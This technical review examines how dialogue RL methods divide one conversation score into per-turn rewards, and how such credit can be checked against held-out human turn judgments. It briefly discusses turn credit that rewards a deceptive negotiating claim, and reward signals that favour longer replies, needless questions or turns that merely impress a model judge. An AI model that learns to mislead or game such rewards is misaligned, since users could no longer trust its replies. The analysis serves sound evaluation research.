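# Checking inferred turn rewards in dialogue against human judgments of individual turns

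## Conversation scores, inferred turn rewards, and two meanings of faithful

Reward redistribution is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. In dialogue, it divides one score for a whole conversation into a value for each of the assistant's replies. Developers then train the assistant on those values, making replies with high values more likely and replies with low values less likely. The values are guesses, because a user who rates a conversation seven out of ten does not say how much each reply contributed to that score. Human judgments of individual replies can be used to check how good the guesses are.

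A *conversation score* is one number or label that a user, a rater or a model gives to a whole dialogue. A *turn* is one utterance by the assistant. *Redistribution* divides the score into a value for each turn, called the turn's *inferred credit*. A *turn judgment* is a human rating of a single turn.

### Why there is often only one score

Training on human feedback usually requires ratings of individual replies. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* that this method suits long conversations badly. Few people will rate every utterance in a half-hour session, but most will answer one question at the end. Their data come from CANDOR, a corpus of 1,656 video conversations averaging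 31 minutes, each followed by a survey that asked how positive or negative the participant had felt. Both speakers in CANDOR are people, so a turn there means one utterance by the speaker whose effect on the other is being scored. A later study of the same corpus, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), reports an average of 159 turns per conversation and names therapy, education and companionship as settings where feedback tends to cover only the session as a whole.

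Developers can train on the conversation score directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task and favours those that scored above the group's average. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling a user's emotions in conversation, points out that every turn in a dialogue then gets the same credit, although some may have calmed the user and others made things worse. The problem grows as conversations get longer. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn, so that dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty. With enough conversations such errors average out, since a bad habit will appear more often in the low-scoring ones. But human scores are scarce, and a reward for each turn would penalise the turn that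 contained the mistake.

### How the methods divide a score

The older methods come from work on simulated robots and video games, where the unit is a step by the agent. Dialogue researchers borrowed them and replaced the step with a turn.

The division that assumes least gives every step an equal share of the final result. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, start from this equal split and then credit each action with its average share over all the episodes that contain it. They call the method Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR). In a small grid world, the same moves recur across episodes, so averaging can give different moves different credit. Long utterances seldom recur word for word, so in dialogue every turn in a conversation in effect gets the same credit, the conversation's score up to a constant factor.

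Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network that, after every step, predicts the final result. A step's credit is the resulting change in the prediction, c_t = g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the prediction after step t. An extra reward at the end corrects for the predictor's error, so that the total still equals the true result.

Another method is regression, which assumes that the conversation score R is roughly the sum of turn rewards r_t, and fits a reward function r so that (R − Σ r_t)² is small across many dialogues. Evaluating every r_t in a long dialogue takes a lot of compute, so Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, draw K turns at random and scale their sum up to the full length. Lee and colleagues build their system, GELI, on this method, called RRD. They add a second term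 to the fit, which pulls a turn's reward towards 1 if the listener's face showed positive feeling and towards 0 if it did not.

More recent systems use a language model to divide the conversation score among turns. In LLM-GELI, the method of *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and the score and is told to split the score over one speaker's utterances. The parts may be positive, negative or zero. The prompt says they must add up to the score, but nothing else enforces this. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, work with pairs of role-playing agents that have private social goals. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives each utterance a weight A_t between 0 and 1 for how much it mattered. The utterance's credit is r_t = G × A_t, where G is the score for reaching the goal. The weights need not sum to 1, so the credits can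 add up to several times G. A "scaled" variant divides by the sum of the weights so that the credits add up to G. Because G runs from 0 to 10, no turn can get negative credit, even if it did harm.

Credit can also draw on evidence from outside the score. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pauses each training conversation after every turn and asks the agent what plan it would write down if the talk ended there, keeping the answer out of the conversation. A program checks the plan against the facts of the scenario and against a twin scenario in which one private fact differs. A turn earns credit if the plan after it does better on these checks than the plan before it. The last turn gets whatever credit remains, so each conversation's total is unchanged.

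### Offline credit and the turn reward model

A language model that divides a conversation's score among its turns is given the whole dialogue, including what happened after each turn. Its output is *offline credit*. Training requires a value for a reply before the rest of the conversation exists, so developers train a *turn reward model* to predict the offline credit from the dialogue up to and including the turn. LLM-GELI and SOTOPIA-RL both do this by minimising the squared difference between prediction and credit. GELI doesn't need this step because the function it fits to the conversation scores takes only the dialogue so far as input.

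Hindsight appears to matter a good deal when labeling turns. Yu and colleagues trained one reward model on labels that GPT-4o assigned after seeing the full episode, and another on labels it assigned from the preceding dialogue alone. On a set of hard scenarios, agents trained with the full-episode labels averaged 7.81 out of 10 for reaching their goals. Agents trained with the other labels averaged 6.69, no better than the 6.76 of a model that had only imitated example conversations. GPT-4o also assigned these scores, which measure how useful the labels were for training, not whether they assigned credit correctly. Still, the scores suggest that the labels carry information from later in the dialogue, which the turn reward model does not have.

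If a user dismisses a suggestion at turn 2 and then adopts it at turn 9, offline credit can reward the suggestion for what happened at turn 9. The turn reward model can at best give it the average credit of similar suggestions in similar situations. LLM-GELI's multimodal variant loses more information, because o3-mini also reads descriptions of the listener's expression and voice, while the reward model receives only text.

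Agreement with human judges therefore has to be tested separately for the offline credit and for the reward model trained on it. Good offline credit can produce a poor reward model, for instance one that relies on the length of replies. A reward model can also rank turns better than the credit it was trained on. IRCR gives every turn in a dialogue the same offline credit, so the credit doesn't rank them, but a model trained to predict it will learn which sorts of turn occur in high-scoring conversations and rank turns accordingly.

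When an assistant is trained to raise the reward of each reply separately, a turn with undeserved credit teaches it to produce more turns like it. Yu and colleagues train this way, cutting each conversation into single turns, and GELI's objective likewise scores one reply at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution which preserves every episode's total reward also preserves the best policies, even when it credits the wrong steps, so bad credit would slow learning without misdirecting it. But this theorem doesn't cover the methods above, because it concerns a learner that maximises the sum of its rewards over the whole episode, and because a learned reward model doesn't preserve the totals exactly.

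### Six turns, three divisions

Suppose an assistant takes six turns to help a user, who scores the conversation 6. A judge rates each turn from 1 to 5 and finds the third one poor. The table compares these ratings with three ways of dividing the user's score among the turns.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |
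| Flat credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Rising credit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Matching credit | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no overall relation. Tied items share the average of their places, so the marks become the ranks (5, 2.5, 1, 5, 2.5, 5), and the rising credit becomes (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5). Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 from every rank and multiplying the two lists turn by turn gives −3, 2, 0, 0, −2 and 3. These products sum to zero, so the correlation is 0. The matching credit has the same ranks as the marks, so its correlation is 1. For the flat credit the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the ranks, which is zero when all the ranks are equal.

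All three divisions add up exactly to the score. One equation in six unknowns leaves five of them free, so a perfect sum doesn't show which turn was the poor one. The form of the method doesn't show this either, because a RUDDER-style predictor yields the rising credit if its successive forecasts are 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, and the matching credit if they are 2, 3, 1, 3, 4, 6.

Ren and colleagues call the regression problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps, and some solutions that fit the scores are of little use for learning. They also show that drawing K turns at random amounts to adding a penalty on the variance of the rewards within a dialogue. For a dialogue of T turns, the penalty is T² × variance × (1/K) × (1 − (K−1)/(T−1)). With six turns and K = 3, it is 7.2 times the variance, which gives 0 for the flat credit, 4.8 for the rising credit and 14.4 for the matching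 credit. Taken by itself, this dialogue therefore pushes RRD away from the answer that agrees with the judge. Other dialogues can counteract this, since one reward function has to fit them all, and turns like the third may go with low scores elsewhere. Whether their effect is strong enough has to be tested, and the scores alone are not enough to test it.

### Two meanings of faithful

Whether the matching credit is the right answer depends on what the credit is for. If the user never noticed the lapse at turn 3 and gave a 6 because the last two turns solved the problem, the rising credit explains the score better, even though it does not follow the judge's ratings.

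Credit is *score-faithful* if it reflects how much each turn changed the conversation score. Zhang's survey supplies a precise version. Start from the state of the conversation just before the turn, let it continue once with the actual reply and once with an alternative, and take the expected difference in the final score:

Δ_t = E[score with the actual reply] − E[score with an alternative reply]

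The answer depends on which alternatives are allowed and who continues the conversation, and both must be stated. Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single quantity called credit. A turn can predict a high score without helping to cause it, as is usually the case with a user's thanks and the assistant's "you're welcome".

These differences need not add up to the conversation score. If either of two turns would have satisfied the user on its own, replacing just one changes nothing, so each gets a difference of zero. Shapley-based credit avoids this by averaging over combinations of turns. A transcript and a score may not determine whether a turn helped or hurt. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden state governs what the agent does and every recorded outcome is a success. The same records fit both a world where the action raises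 the expected result by a half and one where it lowers it by a half.

Credit is *judgment-faithful* if it agrees with human judgments of each turn's quality or contribution. A good turn often also raises the score, in which case credit can be faithful in both senses. Yu and colleagues mention an exception, in which a negotiator makes a misleading claim that helps to secure a better deal. Score-faithful credit for that turn is high because the claim raised the goal score, but a judge rating the turn's quality will mark it down for the deception. Both assessments are correct by their own standards, but an assistant trained on the score-faithful credit learns to mislead.

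SOTOPIA-RL instructs GPT-4o to judge how critical an utterance was to the outcome, and "not the quality of the utterance itself". Yet Yu and colleagues later describe the output of the reward model trained on these labels as reflecting utterance quality. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for testing. Low agreement with quality ratings is not a defect in credit designed to exclude quality, and high agreement does not show that the credit tracks the score.

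The conversation score can also be wrong. In an example from Kang and colleagues, Maya can present well and only wants her slides reviewed, but when she asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch, he says he will take over. A judge of single turns might well rate his reply highly because it sounds kind. Across thirteen language models, 36% of the conversations that a model judge rated 8 or higher for goal completion failed a stricter check. To pass, both sides had to have recorded the same plan, and the plan had to meet both sides' private conditions and be supported by the conversation. Turn rewards that faithfully follow such a score will credit the turns that impressed the judge, whether or not the two sides agreed on a plan that met their needs.

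### What counts as held-out

Turn judgments can test a redistribution method only if they are *held-out*, meaning that nobody used them to train, prompt, tune or select the method. Judgments are not held-out if they appear as examples in the prompt, or if someone used them to choose the value of K or to pick the best of ten prompts.

Yu and colleagues report that they refined their attribution prompt on existing human annotations, so those annotations cannot be used to test it. They also had four annotators label the utterances of 20 dialogues for a further comparison with GPT-4o. These labels can serve as a test if they were not used to refine the prompt. Even then, they show only how well a prompt already adjusted to human judgments works on other dialogues, not whether a language model can find the right turns without that adjustment.

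"Held-out" also has a looser meaning in this literature. Lee and colleagues train the reward function on roughly 30,000 pairs of dialogue history and reply. They call these pairs a held-out set because they keep them apart from the 100,000 or so that they use to update the language model, though strictly the pairs are training data for the reward function.

Exposure during pretraining is harder to rule out. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* uses Llama 2 as its dialogue model because newer Llama models may have trained on CANDOR, which became public in March 2023. o3-mini, the even newer model that divided the conversation scores among turns, may have trained on it too. Any published collection of turn judgments has the same problem if the model that divides the score is newer than the collection. Collecting new judgments and keeping them private until the test is over avoids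 this problem.

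## Checks that need no turn judgments, and what they miss

Private turn judgments are expensive to collect, so papers on redistribution often report cheaper checks. These compare inferred credit with something the researchers already have, such as the conversation score, the listener's facial expressions, the user's next message, the credit assigned by a second language model, or the behaviour of the trained assistant. Each check can catch some errors, but inferred credit can pass any of them and still be assigned to the wrong turns.

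### Sum error

The simplest check is the *sum error*, the average squared gap between the conversation score and the sum of the turn rewards. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports it for the CANDOR conversations, whose scores go up to 100. The table also lists the affect difference, which is a check that uses facial expressions and is explained below.

| Reward function | Sum error | Affect difference |
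|---|---|---|
| Average score for every conversation | 245.5 | 0.000 |
| IRCR | 394.0 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 285.7 | 0.003 |
| RRD (K = 32) | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial affect alone | 1546.2 | 0.256 |
| GELI (RRD plus facial affect) | 176.9 | 0.063 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| LLM-GELI, multimodal | 24.3 | 0.012 |

The top row is a baseline that ignores the conversation and always predicts the average score, so its mean squared error equals the variance of the scores. RUDDER and IRCR both do worse. RRD's mean squared error is about 30% lower than the baseline's. Text-only LLM-GELI's is about 90% lower, which cuts its typical error to 5 points, compared with 16 for the baseline.

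A method with a high sum error can still rank turns well. Each speaker in CANDOR has about 80 turns per conversation. If a reward function scored every turn exactly 0.25 too high, each total would be about 20 points too high. The sum error would be about 400, which is worse than IRCR's, but the turns within every conversation would still be in the right order.

A low sum error shows only that the totals track the score. As the six-turn example showed, a method can have a low sum error and still rank turns badly. LLM-GELI would keep its sum error of 25.0 even if someone shuffled the rewards among the turns of each conversation.

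The 25.0 needs careful interpretation even as a measure of totals. The paper defines the error for the trained reward model, which is not given the score. o3-mini is given the score when it produces its labels, so a low error on those labels would show little more than that it can make them sum to a known total. The older methods' figures match those that Lee and colleagues published a year earlier to the last decimal, which suggests that the later paper reused them. The LLM-based reward models were each trained once and tested on only 40 conversations, and the older methods may have been tested on a different set.

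### Facial affect

The *affect difference* is the average reward of turns that the listener met with a positive expression, minus the average reward of all other turns. A classifier trained on AffectNet, a collection of face images with emotion labels, determines which expressions count as positive. Lee and colleagues expect the difference to be above zero because they assume a positive expression means the listener took the turn well.

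For some methods the check is circular. GELI's training pulls its rewards towards the output of this same classifier, so a difference of 0.063 shows mainly that the training worked. The reward function fitted to facial affect alone has a much larger difference, 0.256, and its totals miss the conversation score by almost 40 points. The check is also partly circular for the multimodal version of LLM-GELI, because o3-mini receives emotion scores from classifiers trained on AffectNet before it assigns credit.

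The text-only version gets no such help, and its difference is −0.001. So a method with almost the best totals in the table gives no extra credit to turns that met with a positive face. Either its credit is wrong or faces are a poor guide to which turns mattered. In a small human study by Lee and colleagues, annotators read the dialogue so far and the speaker's next utterance, without the video, and judged whether it would make the listener feel positive. Their ratings averaged 0.087 higher for utterances that had met with a positive face, a statistically significant but small gap. About 40% of the expressions in the data were positive, so if the annotators called half of the utterances positive, the correlation between face and judgment is about 0.09. A reward function that matched the classifier perfectly could therefore agree with human judges hardly better than chance.

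The measure also mixes turns from different conversations. Suppose one listener smiles at 60% of the turns in a conversation, and another smiles at 20% of the turns in a second conversation of the same length. Flat credit gives each turn 1.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Across both conversations, turns that got a smile then average 1.10 and the others 0.93. The difference of 0.17 is well above GELI's, even though flat credit gives every turn within a conversation the same score.

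### Forecasting the outcome before the end

Researchers can also cut off a dialogue partway and test whether the credit assigned to the turns so far predicts the final score. Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, built a forecaster of this kind for an automated helpdesk. Helpdesk users can ask for a human agent at any point, and the company wanted to send its limited staff to the least satisfied. The data are 1,294 sessions, 840 labeled "satisfying" and 454 labeled "dissatisfying", in which a turn is a user message together with the system's reply. Single turns had no labels, so the researchers could not test the turn scores directly.

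The model reads a dialogue turn by turn and outputs a positive or negative increment for each turn. The satisfaction score at any point is the sum of the increments so far. In training, the model scores one satisfying and one dissatisfying session. It receives a reward of 1 if the satisfying session has the higher total and −1 if not, and reinforcement learning uses this reward to adjust the increments. The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a random satisfying session scores higher than a random dissatisfying one. Chance is 0.5, and the model reached 0.859 on complete dialogues. On dialogues with turns removed from the end, it beat the supervised models it was compared with at every cut, and its lead grew with the number of missing turns.

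This shows that the running total carries early information about the outcome, which the helpdesk needs. But an increment records when evidence of dissatisfaction appeared, and the reply that caused the dissatisfaction may have come earlier. In one session from Liang and colleagues' paper, a user asks why a quick refund isn't available, and the system answers with a standard help article. The model gives this turn +0.250. The user then asks for a human agent, and that turn gets −0.861. Liang and colleagues explain that such a request usually means the user disliked the previous response. If a developer used these increments as rewards, the assistant would learn to send the help article again.

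The delay comes from forecasting, since the forecast at the second turn is made before the user acts at the third. RUDDER also assigns credit by the change in a forecast, so its credit can be late in the same way. Moving the blame back to the second turn would not change the session's total, so the AUC on complete dialogues would also stay the same.

A forecast can also depend on things the assistant had no part in. The model's inputs include the user's apparent intent, how often other users ask the same question, the turn number, and whether the user typed or clicked. In a satisfying session, the user keeps clicking on suggested questions, and the authors attribute the positive increments to the convenience of clicking. Removing the user's intent from the inputs lowered the AUC to 0.783, the largest drop they found, and removing the turn number lowered it to 0.831. The test set has only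 about 194 sessions, which gives an AUC of this size a standard error of roughly 0.026, so the turn number may not matter. A separate test is needed to tell whether credit depends on a turn's position.

### The user's next reply

In the refund session, the user's next message showed which turn had gone wrong. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use such reactions to train agents that talk to customers and operate software tools. They score each segment, which is everything the agent says and does between two user messages. A language model plays the user and, with each message, writes a label for the user's reaction. The agent never sees this label. The preceding segment gets +1 if the user confirms a proposal, ends the conversation satisfied or supplies a fact the agent asked for. It gets −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges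 a solution or changes their mind, and 0 if the reaction is vague or malformed.

Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA) standardises each reaction against reactions at the same point in other attempts at the task. It adds half of the result to the usual GRPO signal from final success or failure, so it supplements the outcome rather than dividing it. Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model, with three training runs per method and size.

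The smaller model was also trained on deliberately spoiled reactions, with one run per condition. It succeeded on 39.4% of tasks with the reactions intact, 34.7% without any, 33.9% with every reaction moved by one segment, and 32.7% with random signs. Both the content of a reaction and its link to the preceding segment therefore seem to matter. The same controls would suit a check of inferred credit, because the credit for a turn should agree better with the reaction to that turn than with the reaction to its neighbour.

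Still, a user's reaction may not reflect the quality of the turn before it. Zhao and colleagues point out that their labels can reward needless questions, that a user may challenge a correct refusal, and that a change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent. Needless questions could distort the signal considerably. In a training run with 154,219 logged segments, the most common reaction was supplying a requested fact, at 36%, while all negative reactions together made up 9%. Credit that simply favoured turns ending in a question would therefore often agree with this signal.

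Users also can't react to what they don't see. FACA was tested only with simulated users, and its largest gains came on telecom tasks, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. On one set of retail tasks, the smaller model's success rate fell from 52.2% to 43.8%. The FACA paper suggests that reactions are less informative when the important work happens inside tools or policy checks. That fits these results but hasn't been tested.

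Agreement with the next reply is a nearly circular check on credit assigned by a language model that has read the whole dialogue. Yu and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4o describes an effective utterance as one that leads to a positive response from the other agent. If GPT-4o follows the prompt, its credit will agree with the next reply whether or not the utterance helped.

### Agreement between language models

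Yu and colleagues had several weaker models label the same utterances as GPT-4o and found correlations above 0.7 between the models' labels. They conclude that a well-designed prompt makes precise credit assignment possible without the strongest models. This check can reveal that labels depend on the choice of model, but high agreement shows only that the models respond to the same features of a dialogue, which may be the wrong ones.

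Models can agree on turn credit even when that credit is inaccurate. Suppose each model's credit is the sum of a turn's true contribution, a bias that all the models share, and the model's own noise, all uncorrelated. If these have variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, any two models' credits correlate at 0.7, while each correlates with the true contribution at √0.2, or about 0.45. If the variance of the true contribution falls to zero and that of the shared bias rises to 0.7, the models still correlate at 0.7, but the differences in credit between turns come entirely from bias and noise.

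Using the same prompt for every model is one source of shared bias. The SOTOPIA-RL prompt includes instructions to avoid giving the top mark to more than one utterance, and to give no more than 1 to an utterance that comes after the goal has been reached. Models that follow these rules will agree with one another even where the rules are wrong. Each reward is also a weight multiplied by the conversation's goal score, so the models' rewards for a conversation share that factor. Pooling rewards from many conversations would raise the correlations through this factor alone.

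Language models make many of the same mistakes when they judge text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better, using pairs with trusted answers, and measured how strongly their errors correlated. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten judges built from five small open models had a ρ of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing models from different companies didn't help, as frontier models from different providers had about the same error correlation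 (0.42) as Google's Gemini models had with each other (0.40).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated judges agree with each other more than with the reference labels. It suggests several possible causes, including literal readings of the rubric, similar training and a reluctance to give top marks, but its data cannot show which are responsible. None of these studies asked models to divide a conversation score, so the exact figures may not carry over, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer shared mistakes in that task.

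Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate both the judges' accuracy and their shared errors. For inferred credit, these labels can come from human turn judgments or from turns of known quality. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on a small set of dialogues, which is much better evidence than the agreement between models.

### Performance of the trained assistant

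Yu and colleagues argue that credit need not match human judgments as long as training on it produces an agent that both human and automated evaluators judge to be better. That standard is reasonable for a developer who only wants a better agent. But an improved agent is weak evidence that the credit is accurate, because the reward model, the training algorithm and the evaluator also affect the result.

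A check on credit and a check on the trained model can give very different results, as they did for RRD. It had the lowest sum error of the methods Lee and colleagues compared, yet Llama 2 trained on its rewards did worse than Llama 2 without this training on all eight measures in their human evaluation. Annotators would have talked again to the RRD-trained model in 11% of cases and to the original in 28%. GELI's reward function still scored the RRD-trained model higher, at 0.507 against 0.493.

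In the human evaluation, annotators felt an emotional connection to 31% of untrained Llama's replies but only 16% of the human speakers' actual replies. The test may partly reward polished writing, which is weak evidence of which turns made the original conversations go well. Results can also depend on the dialogues used for testing. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, the text-only method beat untrained Llama on seven of nine measures on CANDOR, but on only three of nine on SODA, a collection of synthetic dialogues.

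Yu and colleagues tested their reward models in two ways. The first was best-of-N selection, in which a model trained to imitate example conversations writes N candidate replies at each turn and the reward model picks one. This leaves the language model unchanged. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows the resulting goal scores on the hard scenarios, where the imitation model alone scored 6.76.

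| Credit used to train the reward model | Best-of-N | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.79 | 5.61 |
| Scaled | 7.20 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 6.97 | 7.21 |
| Combined | 6.85 | 7.81 |

In SOTOPIA-RL, scaled credit rescales the turn rewards so that they add up to the goal score, while direct credit leaves them unscaled. Combined credit averages direct credit for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. Scaled credit did best in best-of-N selection, and combined credit did best after reinforcement learning. Direct credit ranked between them both times.

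Within any one conversation, the direct and scaled versions differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the utterances identically. Every test of ranking within a dialogue would give them the same result, yet they are almost half a point apart after training. They differ in how they compare utterances from different conversations. For example, an utterance with a weight of 0.9 in a conversation that scored 6 has a direct credit of 5.4. Its scaled credit is 3.6 if the weights in that conversation sum to 1.5, but 1.2 if they sum to 4.5. A reward model trained on scaled credit may therefore learn to give lower rewards to replies typical of long conversations with many important turns.

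Chance could explain part of the reversal. The hard set has 14 scenarios with 10 pairs of agents each, or 140 conversations. If scores for single conversations have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.24. The three best-of-N scores are then too close to rank with confidence, but the 1.07-point gap between scaled and combined credit after reinforcement learning is too large to dismiss as chance.

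Another possible cause is how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the candidates, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward over the replies the initial model tends to write. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this lower bound. Training can therefore be slower with a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly but scores them almost equally than with an inaccurate one. Scaled rewards are smaller than direct ones whenever the weights sum to more than 1. But GRPO, which Yu and colleagues use, normally divides by the standard deviation within each group of attempts, which cancels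 a uniform change of scale. This explanation therefore requires scaled credit to produce a reward model that separates likely replies less clearly, not just one that gives smaller scores.

Reinforcement learning also moves the language model further from its starting point. Best-of-N selection chooses among replies that the imitation model would write anyway, while training produces new kinds of reply, on which the reward model may fail. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on an outside benchmark predicts training results much less well than its accuracy on the training prompts does. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models with quite different benchmark scores train about equally good language models, as long as the scores are above a fairly low threshold. It also finds that results drop when the reward model and the language model start from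 different base models. Yu and colleagues believe that combining several rewards keeps training from overfitting to any one of them. That benefit would hardly show in best-of-N selection, which optimizes much less strongly against the reward model.

Training also made the conversations longer. The imitation model averaged 37 words per utterance and 14 turns per conversation. Training on goal credit alone raised these averages to 52 words and 19 turns, and combined credit raised them to 77 words and 20 turns. Longer conversations give an agent more chances to reach its goal, and GPT-4o, which assigned the goal scores, may give fuller replies higher scores. Human raters scored the earlier SOTOPIA-π method at 5.41, goal credit at 5.80 and combined credit at 5.89, while GPT-4o scored them at 6.84, 7.21 and 7.81. Both rated goal credit almost 0.4 above SOTOPIA-π, but GPT-4o rated combined credit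 a further 0.60 higher and the human raters only 0.09. The human scores are imprecise because they cover only 28 conversations per method, but they give little support to the largest improvement in the table.

The goal score can rise even when the agent is trained on credit for something else. Yu and colleagues report that an agent trained only on credit for maintaining the relationship reached a goal score of 7.24, against 7.21 for the agent trained on goal credit. Readers could not tell from these scores alone which agent's rewards were meant to identify the utterances that achieved the goal.

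## Collecting turn judgments to hold out

Someone has to judge individual utterances to find out which ones achieved the goal. How to interpret agreement between inferred credit and those judgments depends on the question the judges answered, whether they took part in the conversation, what they could see, and how the researchers chose the turns.

### What to ask

Most existing collections contain ratings of quality. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, designed a scheme called Response Quality for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. A reply gets 1 if the system failed to understand the request and 5 if it satisfied the request completely and efficiently. Raters judge each reply on its own, regardless of what happened earlier. Such ratings test whether credit is judgment-faithful, but they are a poor test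 of score-faithfulness, because an excellent answer to a minor request may not change the user's score.

A single rating also doesn't show why the rater chose it. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, asked workers eight specific questions about each response and one about its overall quality. Specific answers can help explain why inferred rewards disagree with human ratings, for instance if the rewards depend on how interesting a reply was but not on whether it was relevant.

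Under the older Interaction Quality scheme, an expert rates the whole dialogue so far after every exchange. A 2 at the eighth exchange may therefore reflect a mistake at the third. In the calls analysed in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013), every dialogue starts at 5, the top of the scale, because nothing has gone wrong yet. It is natural to compare such ratings with the running total of credit. For single turns, researchers can use the change in rating from one exchange to the next, but this is a coarse measure. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) uses the LEGO corpus, a set of calls to a bus information line that average 24 exchanges. If the rating in a 24-exchange call falls from 5 to 1 one step at a time, it changes 4 times and stays the same 19 times.

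Bodigutla and colleagues compared ratings of single replies with ratings of the dialogue so far, using eight users who pursued set goals on Alexa. When three annotators rated single replies, their ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another, and their average rating correlated at 0.76 with the users' own. For three annotators who rated the dialogue so far, these correlations were only 0.20 and 0.32. The sessions mixed unrelated requests, and these annotators could hardly agree on where one task ended and the next began. On bus calls, which have a single purpose, Ultes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between experts' running ratings and the callers' own. Part of that correlation probably comes from starting every call at 5, since the ratings of any two people who mark a call down as it goes wrong will fall together. Ratings of single replies are the better choice for checking turn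 credit.

Judges can instead rate how much a turn helped or hurt the outcome, say from −3 to +3. This comes closer to score-faithfulness. In *What Went Wrong?*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2021) likewise distinguish an utterance's impact on the conversation score from its quality as judged by a person. But to judge contribution, a person has to imagine how the conversation would have gone if the assistant had replied differently, so the rating is an informed guess at the difference Δ_t. The instructions should at least name the outcome and the alternative, because a dull but correct reply helps a lot compared with silence but not at all compared with another competent reply.

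*InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, has ratings of both single turns and whole conversations. These ratings bear on a turn's contribution but don't determine it, because a poor turn in a good conversation may have done no harm, or may have done harm that later turns repaired.

Judges can also compare two turns from the same conversation and pick the better one, which tests quality, or the one that helped more, which tests contribution. Comparisons remove the difference between strict and lenient judges and provide the order of turns needed to measure within-dialogue agreement. They take more work, since ten turns make 45 pairs. They also don't show whether the winning turn did any good, so judges should say separately whether either turn did harm.

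Instructions also have to cover mistakes that result from earlier ones. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, found that annotators had difficulty judging a response when earlier responses had faults. Suppose an assistant gets a date wrong at turn 2 and therefore books the wrong flight at turn 5. Without a rule for such cases, one judge may mark turn 5 down while another excuses it.

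### Who judges

Participants in a conversation know what they wanted from it. For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), Wang, Guo and colleagues recruited 115 people to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of learning with an assistant. After each conversation, the participants rated every assistant turn from 1 to 5. Language models that judged the turns without any information about the user matched these ratings poorly, with Spearman correlations between 0.11 and 0.16. Copying the rating the same person had given to a similar turn in another kind of task gave a correlation of 0.35.

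Much of the variation in these ratings therefore seems to come from the person rather than the reply. Some of it will reflect real differences in what people need, and some will reflect a habit of giving high or low marks. When agreement is measured on ratings pooled across people, a method can score higher by predicting who rates generously. Measuring agreement within each conversation removes that advantage, because the same person rated every turn.

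In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) likewise took ratings from the participants. In 695 conversations, 109 office workers judged how empathic an assistant had been, turn by turn and overall. Their explanations drew on expectations that were not apparent from the conversation. Conversations with even one poor turn got substantially lower overall ratings, which suggests that a conversation's score need not be a sum of turn values.

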